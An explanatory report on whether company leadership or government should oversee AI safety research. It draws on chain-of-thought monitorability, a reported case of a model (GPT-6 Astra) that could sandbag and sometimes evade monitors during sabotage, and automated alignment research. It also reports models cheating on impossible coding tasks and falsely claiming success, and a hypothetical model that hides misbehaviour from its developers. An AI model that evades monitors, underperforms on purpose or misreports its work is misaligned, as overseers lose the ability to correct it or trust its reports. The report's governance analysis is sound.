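# Who should oversee AI safety research: company leadership or government institutions

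## What it means to oversee AI safety research, and who does it now

AI safety research is technical work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through unintended behavior or misuse. Much of it happens inside frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The executives in charge of building those models are often also in charge of the search for their faults, and they decide what to do when a researcher finds one. Britain and the United States have set up institutes that test AI models, and California and the European Union have adopted rules that require developers to document how they manage severe risks. People disagree about how much of this decision-making should move from company leaders to public bodies.

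### Capabilities, alignment and safety

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) counts as alignment work both studying a network's inner workings to detect deception and deliberately building small misaligned models to see how they behave, though neither changes the model that a company sells. Safety research is a broader term that covers alignment research together with work on testing, monitoring and preventing misuse of AI systems.

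These definitions classify research by its purpose, but one project can serve several purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained to give more of the kind they preferred. Researchers have used this method both to improve text summaries and to make models decline harmful requests. OpenAI used it on GPT-4 in two rounds, first for helpfulness and later for harmlessness. Guest and colleagues recount that a tester who posed as an anti-AI radical after only the helpfulness round reported that the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. That round had made GPT-4 more useful to customers but also more dangerous if misused. An executive who saw only the words "human feedback" in a project plan could not have known which effect the work would have.

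An overseer has to ask how much each project reduces risk compared with how much it adds to capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposed that safety researchers check whether their method also raises scores that correlate with general capability, and prefer methods that leave those scores roughly unchanged. But *Safetywashing* (2024) tested dozens of models and found that many benchmarks presented as measures of safety correlate highly with general capability. A company could therefore report rising safety scores simply because its models had become more capable.

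### Five tasks and one invented case

Overseeing AI safety research consists of five tasks: choosing the questions, allocating people and computing power, judging results, deciding what the results change, and deciding who may see and discuss them. This division is the report's own, and it lets readers compare possible overseers by which tasks each one actually does.

Suppose a team at a frontier company is testing a new reasoning model some weeks before its planned release. Reasoning models write out their steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and companies use automated monitors to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. The team finds that the text no longer shows why the model acts. For example, the model changes a setting it had no permission to touch, and the reasoning just before the change is about something else.

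The case is hypothetical, but it closely resembles a real one. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its model GPT-6 Astra but still released it (Davies and Bearman, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

Someone has to decide whether to study the finding further and what to ask. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, list several ways a model's written reasoning can become harder to monitor. If training rewards only correct final answers, the text may drift away from ordinary English. If training grades the reasoning itself, the model may learn to write what graders like to see. A new architecture may let the model do more of its thinking in internal numbers that nobody can read. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds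 another possible cause, rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted. Each possible cause calls for a different study, and most involve a choice that colleagues made for good commercial reasons.

Suspicion about Astra focused on its architecture. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) describes a "looped" design, which passes data through the same block of layers several times without producing text in between. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons unrelated to such changes. Davies and Bearman add that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Outsiders cannot determine who is right, and the person who sets OpenAI's research agenda also chooses which explanation to test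 first.

The study then needs people and machines. To test the architecture, the team would probably want to train a comparison model without it. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, so an ordinary model of equal performance could need two to ten times as much. Other teams want the same machines for the next product. Even if a company does no further research, it may need more computing power to respond to the finding. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's tool-using work for customers, at "significant compute cost" according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

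The overseer needs technical judgement to decide whether the finding is sound, because "the reasoning does not show why the model acts" can mean several things. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (a person can follow the text) and coverage (the text contains all the steps the answer needed) from faithfulness (the text reflects how the model really reached its answer). A model can write clear, complete reasoning that it made up after settling on an answer. Testers look for this by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The text may also support hidden computation without showing it, so testers alter the text and check whether the answer changes as it should. Or the model may hide information in its choice of words, in which case its performance should fall when testers paraphrase the text. Davies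 and Bearman stress that no single test catches all three failures, so a good score on one test does not rule out the other failures.

OpenAI's evidence on Astra leaves much room for judgement, even after a lot of testing. OpenAI reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning, that it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. Most of this came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign of hidden codes. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it reported, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Astra could have drawn fewer flags because it behaves better or because its reasoning reveals less. A reviewer would want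 to know how heavily the flags depend on that reasoning before putting much weight on the number.

Korbak and colleagues describe what company leaders could do before a release if a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. They could return to a version from before the decline, accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment, or go ahead with the less readable architecture and document the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A safety framework like this is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated danger level.

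Written danger levels still require judgement. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, the middle of three tiers for loss of control covers models that can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors of the chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra can "sometimes" evade its monitors. Someone has to decide whether "sometimes" amounts to "reliably", and the company calls most of these tiers exploratory. OpenAI published its account of the decline on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. It justified the release by saying that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall and that broader monitoring added further protection. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough on its own to preserve readable reasoning.

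The invented team may want to publish what it found, or at least warn colleagues at other companies whose models could be changing in the same way. It could have legitimate reasons to hold back, because raw reasoning can contain dangerous information, competitors can train their own models on it, and some alignment findings would help people build more capable systems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) mentions more mundane reasons, including commercial disadvantage and researchers' reluctance to go through the process of writing a paper. Disclosure of a decline like Astra's is voluntary and rests mainly on the company's private tests, which outsiders can hardly repeat without the reasoning text. OpenAI does undertake to report safety incidents to the authorities where the law requires it, but a worrying test result may not count as an incident if no harm has occurred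 yet.

### Who performs the tasks today

The possible overseers differ a good deal in how many of the five tasks they touch.

- Executives and heads of safety run the research from day to day, and inside their company they perform all five tasks. One person may answer for both kinds of work. When OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president role, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). The title of head of safety survived: in August a spokesperson said that the leaders of OpenAI's research on severe risks all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).
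- Boards of directors supervise the executives. Their part is mainly in deciding what results change, and at OpenAI it consists of overseeing decisions that leadership has made. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have also obliged OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).
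- Government AI institutes test models and do or fund safety research, usually without power to give companies orders. They choose questions and allot resources for their own work, and they judge company models that they get to see. The American one, CAISSI, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under its old name CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, and it described the improvements that follow as voluntary. It has since stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).
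- Regulators enforce the law, and so far they bear mostly on who gets to see what. The duties that OpenAI says it is meeting, under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, include describing its methods in public and reporting serious incidents. They leave the research agenda and the computing budget with the company.
- Independent evaluators judge results, with whatever access a company grants. METR, a non-profit, obtained internal models and their raw reasoning from several developers for a pilot risk assessment, under agreed terms. Some evaluators would go further and work inside the company, as embedded evaluators.

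In the invented case, an institute or an evaluator might confirm the finding if the company gives it access. A regulator might learn of the finding later. The company's leaders would decide whether to fund the follow-up study and whether to delay the release.

### Doing, paying and deciding

People arguing about oversight often conflate who does the research, who pays for it, and who has the final say over what is done with the results.

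Counts of published papers don't support the common claim that companies carry out most AI safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 academic papers on safety and reliability and 255 corporate ones at selected institutions from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers on generative AI, about 20 percent compared with 14 percent for academic institutions, and the corporate work was concentrated in alignment and testing. These counts leave out unpublished company research and give a study of a small public model the same weight as a study of an unreleased frontier model. The companies' share of the work on the most capable models could well be much larger than these figures suggest.

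Funding is divided differently. A private donor and Goodfire, a company that works on interpreting AI models, supported the study on misspecified rewards. Public money exists too, but companies spend far more. In 2021 the US federal government allotted $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI of every kind, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Guest and colleagues advise public funders to put their smaller sums into work that mainly reduces risk, since companies already have strong reasons to pay for work that makes their systems more useful. A government that took this advice would gain influence over which questions researchers study, but no say over which systems companies release.

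A company can keep the final say even when outsiders have done much of the thinking. The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had authors from UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), independent evaluators and the leading companies, including Pachocki of OpenAI. It recommended that developers publish measurements of how far their models' reasoning can be monitored, and take those measurements into account when deciding what to train and release. It also allowed for releasing a less monitorable model if a broader assessment of risk supported it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI published its evidence on Astra, much as the paper had recommended. OpenAI's leadership made the broader assessment, and the government and non-profit researchers who had helped to write the paper had no vote.

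## Does skill in managing capabilities research carry over to alignment research?

The people who make these decisions at frontier companies have mostly spent their careers making AI systems more capable. That experience prepares them for some parts of overseeing alignment research better than others. A research manager hires people, chooses projects, runs large experiments, interprets the results and stops failing work. In capabilities research, a score usually helps by showing fairly quickly whether the work succeeded. Only some alignment research has such a score.

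### Which work has a score

Capabilities researchers can count the mathematics problems a model solves, or the programs it writes that pass tests. These scores have flaws, but a manager who trusts a misleading score tends to find out, because customers notice when a high-scoring model cannot do their work.

Alignment research can be scored in a comparable way when somebody already knows the right answer. Testers who plant sabotage in a set of coding tasks can count how many cases a monitor catches. Researchers who train a small model to lie about some subjects can check whether their lie detector picks out the lies. Tests of whether a model's reasoning is faithful work the same way, using planted hints. A capabilities manager can run projects like these much as usual, by setting a target, comparing methods and dropping the weaker ones.

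Researchers can't directly check the answers to some of the most important questions, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well when it has a real opportunity to do harm, or whether a method that works on current models will work on much more capable ones. They have to use substitute measures, which can improve while the problem remains. Holden Karnofsky, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), describes how researchers might one day discover this. Developers train the misbehaviour out of a system until it looks extremely well behaved, but tools for examining its internal workings then reveal that it checks every situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. A manager who tracked the rate of observed misbehaviour would have seen steady progress throughout.

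Running large experiments depends less on having such a score than any other part of the job does. Someone has to book the machines, keep the training run from crashing and catch errors in the data, whether the model will be sold or only studied. A capabilities manager would know better than almost anyone how to train the comparison model that the invented team wanted, and what it would cost.

Skill in hiring is harder to carry over. A manager can ask what a candidate's earlier models scored, or how much a candidate's monitor improved on the previous one. If the candidate studies whether models conceal their aims, the manager has to rely on publications and reputation, and needs a way to tell whether the reputation is deserved.

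Scores also make it easier to choose projects. A capabilities team can try ten ideas on small models and devote its computing power to the two that raise the score. An alignment team can run small trials too, but when a question has no score, somebody has to interpret each outcome, and a positive result on a small model may be weak evidence about a large one. A manager used to quick feedback could end up filling the programme with measurable projects because their progress is visible.

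The fall in GPT-6 Astra's flags for misaligned behaviour shows how hard alignment results can be to interpret, since better behaviour and less revealing reasoning could both produce it. Capabilities managers also have to interpret results. For example, a model may have seen the test questions in training, but a manager can usually check with a fresh set of questions. More tests of the same kind would not show whether Astra's behaviour had improved.

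A manager can usually tell that a capabilities project is failing because the score stays flat, but a failing alignment project can look like a success. Suppose a team builds a detector for deception, runs it on a new model and finds nothing. Either the model is not deceptive or the detector does not work. A good manager would insist on testing the detector on models deliberately made deceptive, but would still have to ask whether deception that arises by itself resembles the planted kind. Knowing to ask that question takes knowledge of alignment, which a manager may never need during a long career in capabilities research.

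### The case for transfer

Capabilities and alignment research use the same models, training code and machines, and often the same staff and methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This shared knowledge can help even with questions where no score measures progress. For example, most of the suspected causes of unreadable reasoning in a model are decisions about how to build and train it. The person who made those decisions may recognise a side effect that an outside alignment specialist would take weeks to trace.

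Some defenders of company control argue more broadly that making AI safe depends mainly on technical competence and skill in managing technical people, and that a company such as Google DeepMind has far more of both than any government. They think even a technically strong body like the US National Security Agency would do worse, because it does not specialise in AI.

The claim that this skill carries over is convincing for large experiments. Frontier companies have trained the most capable models in the world, and they could not have done that without managing technical people well. But that record is little evidence of how well they judge alignment results. A company can misjudge its alignment research for years and still build an excellent product, as long as the errors concern behaviour that has not yet caused visible problems.

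Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, places more hope in leaders' drive than in their knowledge. He imagines several top companies adopting a voluntary standard against releasing or greatly scaling up a dangerous model without strong assurances of security and alignment. Even a standard that companies could game would make it more painful to go ahead with a model they cannot show to be safe. Leaders might then turn their "results-oriented leadership effort" to safety. He would like an executive who, he suggests, may now answer critics with "We have a big safety team, what more do you want?" to be asking staff, "We really need to make better alignment progress, where are we on that?"

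Leaders who are good at getting results could make a real difference to a neglected safety team, because they clear obstacles, reassign staff and computers, and keep asking until something happens. But someone has to be able to tell them whether the research is progressing. If the project has a score, the team can report it. Otherwise, staff who know that the chief executive wants progress may look for a number that rises, and an executive without a background in alignment may accept it as evidence of progress.

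Karnofsky discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also concedes that it is hard to tell reliably whether a given company's leaders will avoid doing great harm. His hope therefore depends on outside pressure to direct those leaders' efforts, and he leaves open whether they could tell good alignment work from bad.

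### The client who cannot judge the expert

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people in this position mostly cannot. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) is about plans to have AI systems do the research, but he builds his argument from cases of people hiring other people, and it applies equally well to an executive with a safety team.

Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this is what happens by default when people outsource intellectual work they could not do themselves, because they do not know what to ask for or which requests make sense.

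Wentworth then argues that the sketch is too optimistic, since it assumes the client has already found a competent and honest expert. A client who knows little about the subject has no reliable way to do that. He quotes the programmer and essayist Paul Graham, who observed that people without taste in design cannot hire a great designer. They can't judge the portfolio, and prizes and past jobs depend a lot on fashion and networking. A clueless client is at least as likely to hire someone equally clueless, or someone who understands the problems and is willing to hide them, as to hire an honest expert.

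The client also can't tell good work from bad once it arrives. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. The boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust its answer. The boss considered deception but missed that the answer is worthless anyway, because a prediction of what people typically write is no evidence about the plan. Wentworth guesses that at least 30 percent of the people who want to hand alignment work to AI would spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler.

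Finally, the client does not notice that anything has gone wrong. Wentworth considers this worse than the failure itself, because people usually get by in unfamiliar territory through trial and error, and a client who sees no error has nothing to correct. For the same reason, a capabilities manager's long experience, gained in work where errors showed up, may be less useful here than one would expect.

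Wentworth considers better tools as a partial remedy. He recalls a story about an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever looked just like the flap lever next to it. A small rubber wheel on the gear lever solved the problem. A company could try something similar with checklists and standard report forms for its executives. But whoever writes the checklist has to know which mistakes to guard against, so the company still needs an expert.

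His preferred remedy is a client who knows more. Even partial knowledge helps, since a boss who had thought about several ways alignment can fail would be more likely to catch the error in the example, though far from certain to. This is fairly encouraging for company leaders, who can learn and already understand the models better than most people. But Wentworth adds a harder condition, that the knowledge must be about systems much smarter than people, on which he expects many of today's tricks to fail. Today's alignment researchers have no such systems to test their ideas on, so the warning applies to heads of safety as well as to chief executives.

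A later reviewer of Wentworth's post, apparently the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, accepts his three dangers (misunderstanding the expert, trusting a bad one and not noticing) but finds him uncharitable to the people he criticises, who rely on the principle that checking an idea is easier than producing it. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found. If the principle were mostly false, the reviewer argues, someone who solved alignment would be no more likely to convince others than someone with a wrong solution, and the world does not seem to work like that.

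The principle that checking work is easier than producing it is a good reply to the strong reading of Wentworth, that only an expert can get any value from experts. It is a weaker defence of a particular manager, because checking can be much easier than producing and still be too hard for someone with little background and a release date in three weeks. Scientific fields take years and many critics to sort good ideas from bad. The difficulty of checking also depends on the work. A manager can check a claim that a monitor caught 80 of 100 planted attacks by having another team repeat the test. But to check a claim that a model has no hidden aims, the manager would have to know what the researchers failed to look for.

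The reviewer adds that experts could be trained to explain their work as usefully as possible, but a client who knows little about alignment cannot test whether experts who explain easy subjects well will explain alignment well. A reckless company could also consult its expert and then go ahead with an overconfident plan. The reviewer sees some promise in a cautious, step-by-step approach with long reflection and strong safeguards, though nobody yet knows how to build some of those safeguards.

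People often work productively with experts they cannot judge, as most patients do with doctors. But patients usually find out whether they got better, and they choose among doctors whom other doctors have examined and licensed. Managers of alignment research have neither advantage on the questions without a score.

### What a manager's mistakes do to the results

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on a manager's ability to spot bad work. Suppose a safety team submits 100 results in a year, of which 40 are sound. The manager approves 90 percent of the sound results, or 36. The table gives three possible approval rates for the unsound results.

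| Unsound results approved | Sound results passed | Unsound results passed | Total passed | Share of passed results that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 12 | 48 | 75% |
| 60% | 36 | 36 | 72 | 50% |
| 90% | 36 | 54 | 90 | 40% |

Before review, the odds that a result is sound are 40 to 60. Approval multiplies those odds by the manager's approval rate for sound work divided by the approval rate for unsound work. For the manager who passes 20 percent of unsound results, the factor is 90/20, or 4.5, and the odds become 3 to 1. For the manager who passes 60 percent, the factor is 1.5 and the odds become even. If a manager approves sound and unsound work at the same rate, the factor is 1, and approved results are no more likely to be sound than results were before review.

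A chief executive comparing the first two managers might well prefer the worse one, whose team delivers 72 approved results instead of 48. Researchers with sound work have no complaint, since both managers pass 36 of their results. Nobody can work out the last column without knowing which results were unsound. In capabilities research, unsound results tend to become apparent when the next model fails to improve, and the manager learns to catch more of them. Without that feedback, a manager could stay at 60 percent indefinitely.

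Wentworth and the reviewer disagree largely about which row is realistic. If checking research is much easier than producing it, a manager who could not have produced any of the 36 sound results might still approve only a fifth of the unsound ones. On Wentworth's view, an ignorant client would do much worse. Neither offers a measurement. A company could get a rough one by adding reports with known flaws to those its executives review and counting how many they catch, although this would only cover the kinds of flaw that somebody already knows how to plant.

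### Expert leaders in universities and hospitals

Outside AI, researchers have compared organisations led by experts in the work with organisations led by non-experts or less distinguished experts. Amanda Goodall, a management scholar, has done much of this research. *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (Goodall, 2009) covers 55 British universities and the 157 people who led them over about twenty years. Goodall measured leaders' scholarship by their citations, adjusted for field because a highly cited molecular biologist can have ten times as many as a highly cited social scientist. She measured universities' performance by how many of their departments won top grades when panels of academics assessed research across the country in 1992, 1996 and 2001.

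Universities whose leaders were cited more often later improved more. The ten that gained the most top-rated departments between 1992 and 2001 had leaders with an average citation score of 9.6, compared with 3.1 for the ten that gained the fewest. Ten extra points on a leader's score in the early 1990s were associated with a gain of about 2.4 more top-rated departments by 2001, and this figure hardly changed when Goodall controlled for the university's income and the leader's age and field.

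These correlations may not mean that cited leaders improve research, because a university that has already decided to improve its research may hire a famous scholar as part of the effort. Goodall tested one version of this worry and found that universities with strong results in 1992 did not go on to have leaders who were significantly more cited in 2001. She could not test whether performance changed after a change of leader. Leaders' scores in 1996 also did not significantly predict improvement from 1996 to 2001. She suggests that leaders need more time to make a difference, but the link did appear over the shorter period from 1992 to 1996.

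*Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments* (Goodall, McDowell and Singell, 2015) found a similar pattern at a level closer to that of a research team. The study followed 169 heads of 58 American economics departments. When one head's citations were one standard deviation higher than another's, the department's later output in leading journals rose by an extra half a standard deviation. Once the analysis included citations, the number of papers the head had published made no difference. The researchers caution that the study cannot establish cause. They also counted citations up to 2012, including those that came after the head's appointment, so a department's success could have drawn attention to its head's earlier work.

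Hospitals offer a comparison between experts and professional managers as leaders. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) studied the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) and checked whether each chief executive had trained as a doctor. Doctors ran 51 of the top 100 cancer hospitals, but only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals nationwide. Hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But Goodall looked at a single year, and she warns that the best hospitals may simply prefer to hire doctors. The index also includes hospitals' reputation among physicians.

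Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann (2020) later found more mixed results in 370 German hospitals, using 2016 data and controlling for size, ownership, competition and the chief executive's tenure. Hospitals led by doctors had fewer deaths from pneumonia and more satisfied patients. Those led by managers with business or economics degrees had better results in hip and knee surgery and somewhat better finances, though the difference in finances was only weakly significant. They conclude that having a doctor in charge does not straightforwardly mean better medical care.

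This evidence mildly supports having a researcher in charge of research at AI companies. It does not show whether an alignment researcher would lead alignment research better than a capabilities researcher would, because none of these studies compared leaders who were experts in the work with leaders who were experts in a neighbouring field.

One finding in the university study supports the idea that this skill carries over. Whether the leader came from the sciences or from the humanities and social sciences had no clear effect, so a distinguished physicist can apparently oversee historians. Perhaps people who have done excellent research can recognise it in other fields. But the historians also had their own department head, and panels of outside academics graded their work. A chief executive overseeing an alignment team may have no such help in judging results the company keeps private.

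Goodall also interviewed 26 university heads in Britain and the United States about why scholars might lead better. They said scholars have more credibility with academic staff, understand the core business, and have themselves met the standard they set, and that appointing a scholar signals that research matters. At an AI company, the same reasons could work against alignment research. Staff may see a celebrated builder of models as credible and take the appointment as a sign that building models matters most.

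### How research managers compare with other managers

Managing research takes more than technical knowledge, and people promoted for that knowledge often seem to lack the other skills. A working group of the Industrial Research Institute, an American association for corporate research managers, studied this between 2008 and 2011. According to *R&D Leadership Skills and Styles* (Gritzo, Carpenter and Fusfeld, 2011), the group held roundtable discussions with award-winning research leaders. It also compared research and development managers with other managers, using databases from the Center for Creative Leadership, a leadership training organization.

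*Success Factors in R&D Leadership* (Gritzo, Fusfeld and Carpenter, 2017) reports that people generally saw R&D managers as less effective than other managers on most measures of leadership, with a few exceptions that were mostly technical. A 2020 newsletter summary of the paper gives the number of respondents as 47,000, counting both managers and their raters. In one set of questionnaires, R&D managers scored higher than other managers on only 3 of 115 positive attributes: mastering new technical knowledge quickly, being creative, and staying calm when colleagues were off sick.

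The summary lists among R&D managers' weaknesses a failure to resolve conflicts among staff and an unwillingness to take the lead on unpopular but necessary actions. R&D Today adds that people saw them as poor at addressing incompetence. These weaknesses matter for oversight, which can require unpopular actions such as delaying a model that colleagues have worked on for a year. However, these are ratings, and they don't show whether the managers' projects failed more often. Colleagues in a research laboratory may also judge their managers by different standards from colleagues in sales.

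A much smaller study, *Identifying competencies that predict effectiveness of R&D managers*, compared highly effective managers with typical ones in a group of 35 first-level managers at a US government research centre. The highly effective managers were more skilled at managing groups and more sensitive to other people. They had begun to develop these skills when young, before they started work.

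Good general management seems to help research too. Goodall and colleagues cite a study by McCormack, Propper and Smith, who interviewed 248 department heads at British universities. Departments with better management practices did better in both research and teaching, and practice within the department mattered more than the university's central personnel office. An executive who manages people well may therefore help a safety team without understanding all its findings. The evidence also gives no reason to expect an alignment researcher promoted to the same post to manage better, since the weaknesses shown in the ratings are common to technical managers in general.

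### Officials who may lack both kinds of expertise

A government official faces the same test with less relevant experience. Officials may have run large organisations and handled conflict well, but most have never managed a big training run or reviewed an alignment experiment. When work has a score, an official can track it but may not know that many safety benchmark scores rise simply because models become more capable. Where there is no score, Wentworth's argument applies more strongly to officials than to company executives, who at least know how the models were developed.

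An official who cannot tell sound results from unsound ones does not improve the mix by being strict. In the invented example, if the official approves 10 percent of each kind, 4 sound results and 6 unsound ones pass, so 40 percent are sound, the same as before review. Strictness does reduce the number of unsound results that anyone acts on, from 60 to 6. If acting on just one of them could be catastrophic, that might be worth losing 36 sound results. But this is an argument for delay, and it applies equally to a company executive willing to wait.

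The obvious remedy is to hire specialists, if a government can attract and pay them. If an official follows the advice of a specialist as good as the manager in the table's top row, 75 percent of the results the official approves will be sound. Having a second specialist with the same error rates review what the first approved would raise this to about 93 percent, if the two make their mistakes independently. If they trained in the same place and overlook the same flaws, the second review adds little. A government that recruits all its specialists from the companies it oversees should expect them to overlook some of the same flaws.

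An official with no background in alignment who hires specialists still has to judge which ones are good, and can be misled by a confident candidate just as an executive can. Prestigious past jobs are the kind of evidence Graham warned about. The official can ask several established researchers, which helps if the field broadly agrees on who does good work. When the specialists disagree about whether a model is safe to release, someone without their training may still have to decide.

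Putting a specialist in charge avoids that difficulty, but specialists can favour their own profession. Pilny and Roesel (2020) studied health ministers in the German states, who have great power over hospital capacity and infrastructure. Ministers who had trained as doctors expanded hospitals' capacity and funding, and hospitals hired more doctors. The hospitals' output barely changed, so productivity grew much more slowly. Hospital doctors, however, tended to become more satisfied with their jobs. Pilny and Roesel conclude that the medical profession in particular benefits from having doctors in office. An alignment researcher in charge of a public research budget might likewise favour what researchers want, such as more posts and more computing power. Economists could detect the effect in Germany because hospitals count their patients, but a finance ministry would struggle to measure the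 output of research into whether models hide their aims.

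## Judging alignment research done by AI systems

Company executives and government officials may soon have to judge automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work while people set the aims and check the results. In a follow-up to his post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Joshua Clymer (2025) described automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies.

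### Why companies plan to automate alignment research

The main argument for the plan, made by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that human experts will probably run out of time if AI systems greatly speed up capabilities research while alignment research still depends on a few people. AI labour is also cheap. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that running one automated researcher cost roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour.

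*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at UK AISI, sketches how the plan might work. A company starts with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that can write code and run experiments. It confirms that they are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). These agents help study the next, more capable generation. If the evidence looks good enough, that generation joins the work on the one after it. People do less of the research at each step, until their role resembles that of a funding body reading reports from the projects it pays for.

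At that point, judging results is the overseer's hardest task. An executive can still choose aims and allocate computing power, but doing either well depends on knowing which earlier results were sound. There would also be far more results to judge. In the earlier invented example, the better manager let through 12 unsound results out of 100 submissions. If AI systems submitted 10,000 results with the same mix, that manager would let through 1,200 unsound ones and have a hundred times as much to read.

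An overseer who can't follow a human colleague's work often has good evidence that the colleague is at least trying to do it well. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for AI systems. Wentworth's client, who could not tell good experts from bad ones, would be worse off with an AI expert than a human one.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail disastrously even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They worry that the research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices. They set aside the case where the research finds no way to align the next model, because the company would then know it had failed.

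The plan is meant to produce what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. To be useful, the estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. They distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Experts can reliably agree on whether the answer to a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, is right. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria. Some are still easy to check, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. In "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", human judgement is also systematically flawed.

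Two tasks of this kind matter most for a safety assessment. The first is judging how relevant a test is to the property the company cares about, since researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. The second is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same weaknesses. A footnote in the paper adds a third task, steering a whole body of research, so the difficulty also affects how an overseer chooses questions and allocates resources.

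Human researchers also make mistakes on such tasks. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Science usually recovers from errors like this because later work exposes them. In alignment, however, a company might discover its error only after releasing a misaligned model.

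Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research:

- Developers train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of. The errors that remain will tend to be the ones those judges miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that people would not, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
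- A solution for AI systems far more capable than people may rest on arguments that no person can follow.
- Copies of one model share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data and training process. A thousand copies may all make the same mistake, while a thousand people would be more likely to differ.

The full paper also mentions volume, since reviewers with too much to read may hurry.

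These reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often errors in AI and human alignment research escape review. The first reason has the strongest evidence. When developers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent. But Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The third reason concerns future systems, so nobody can test it yet.

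### How sound studies can add up to a wrong answer

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their behaviour.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is scheming. Ten studies then each produce a reassuring result that would be twice as likely if the model were not scheming. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is not scheming, bringing them to 1,024 to 1, or about a 0.1 percent chance of scheming.

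Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one theory, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the studies provide no evidence, and the chance of scheming is still 50 percent. That possibility alone contributes 5 percentage points, so the overall chance is about 5 percent, or fifty times the first estimate. Another hundred favourable studies based on the same theory would not bring it below 5 percent, though an executive who saw all 110 might understandably think they had.

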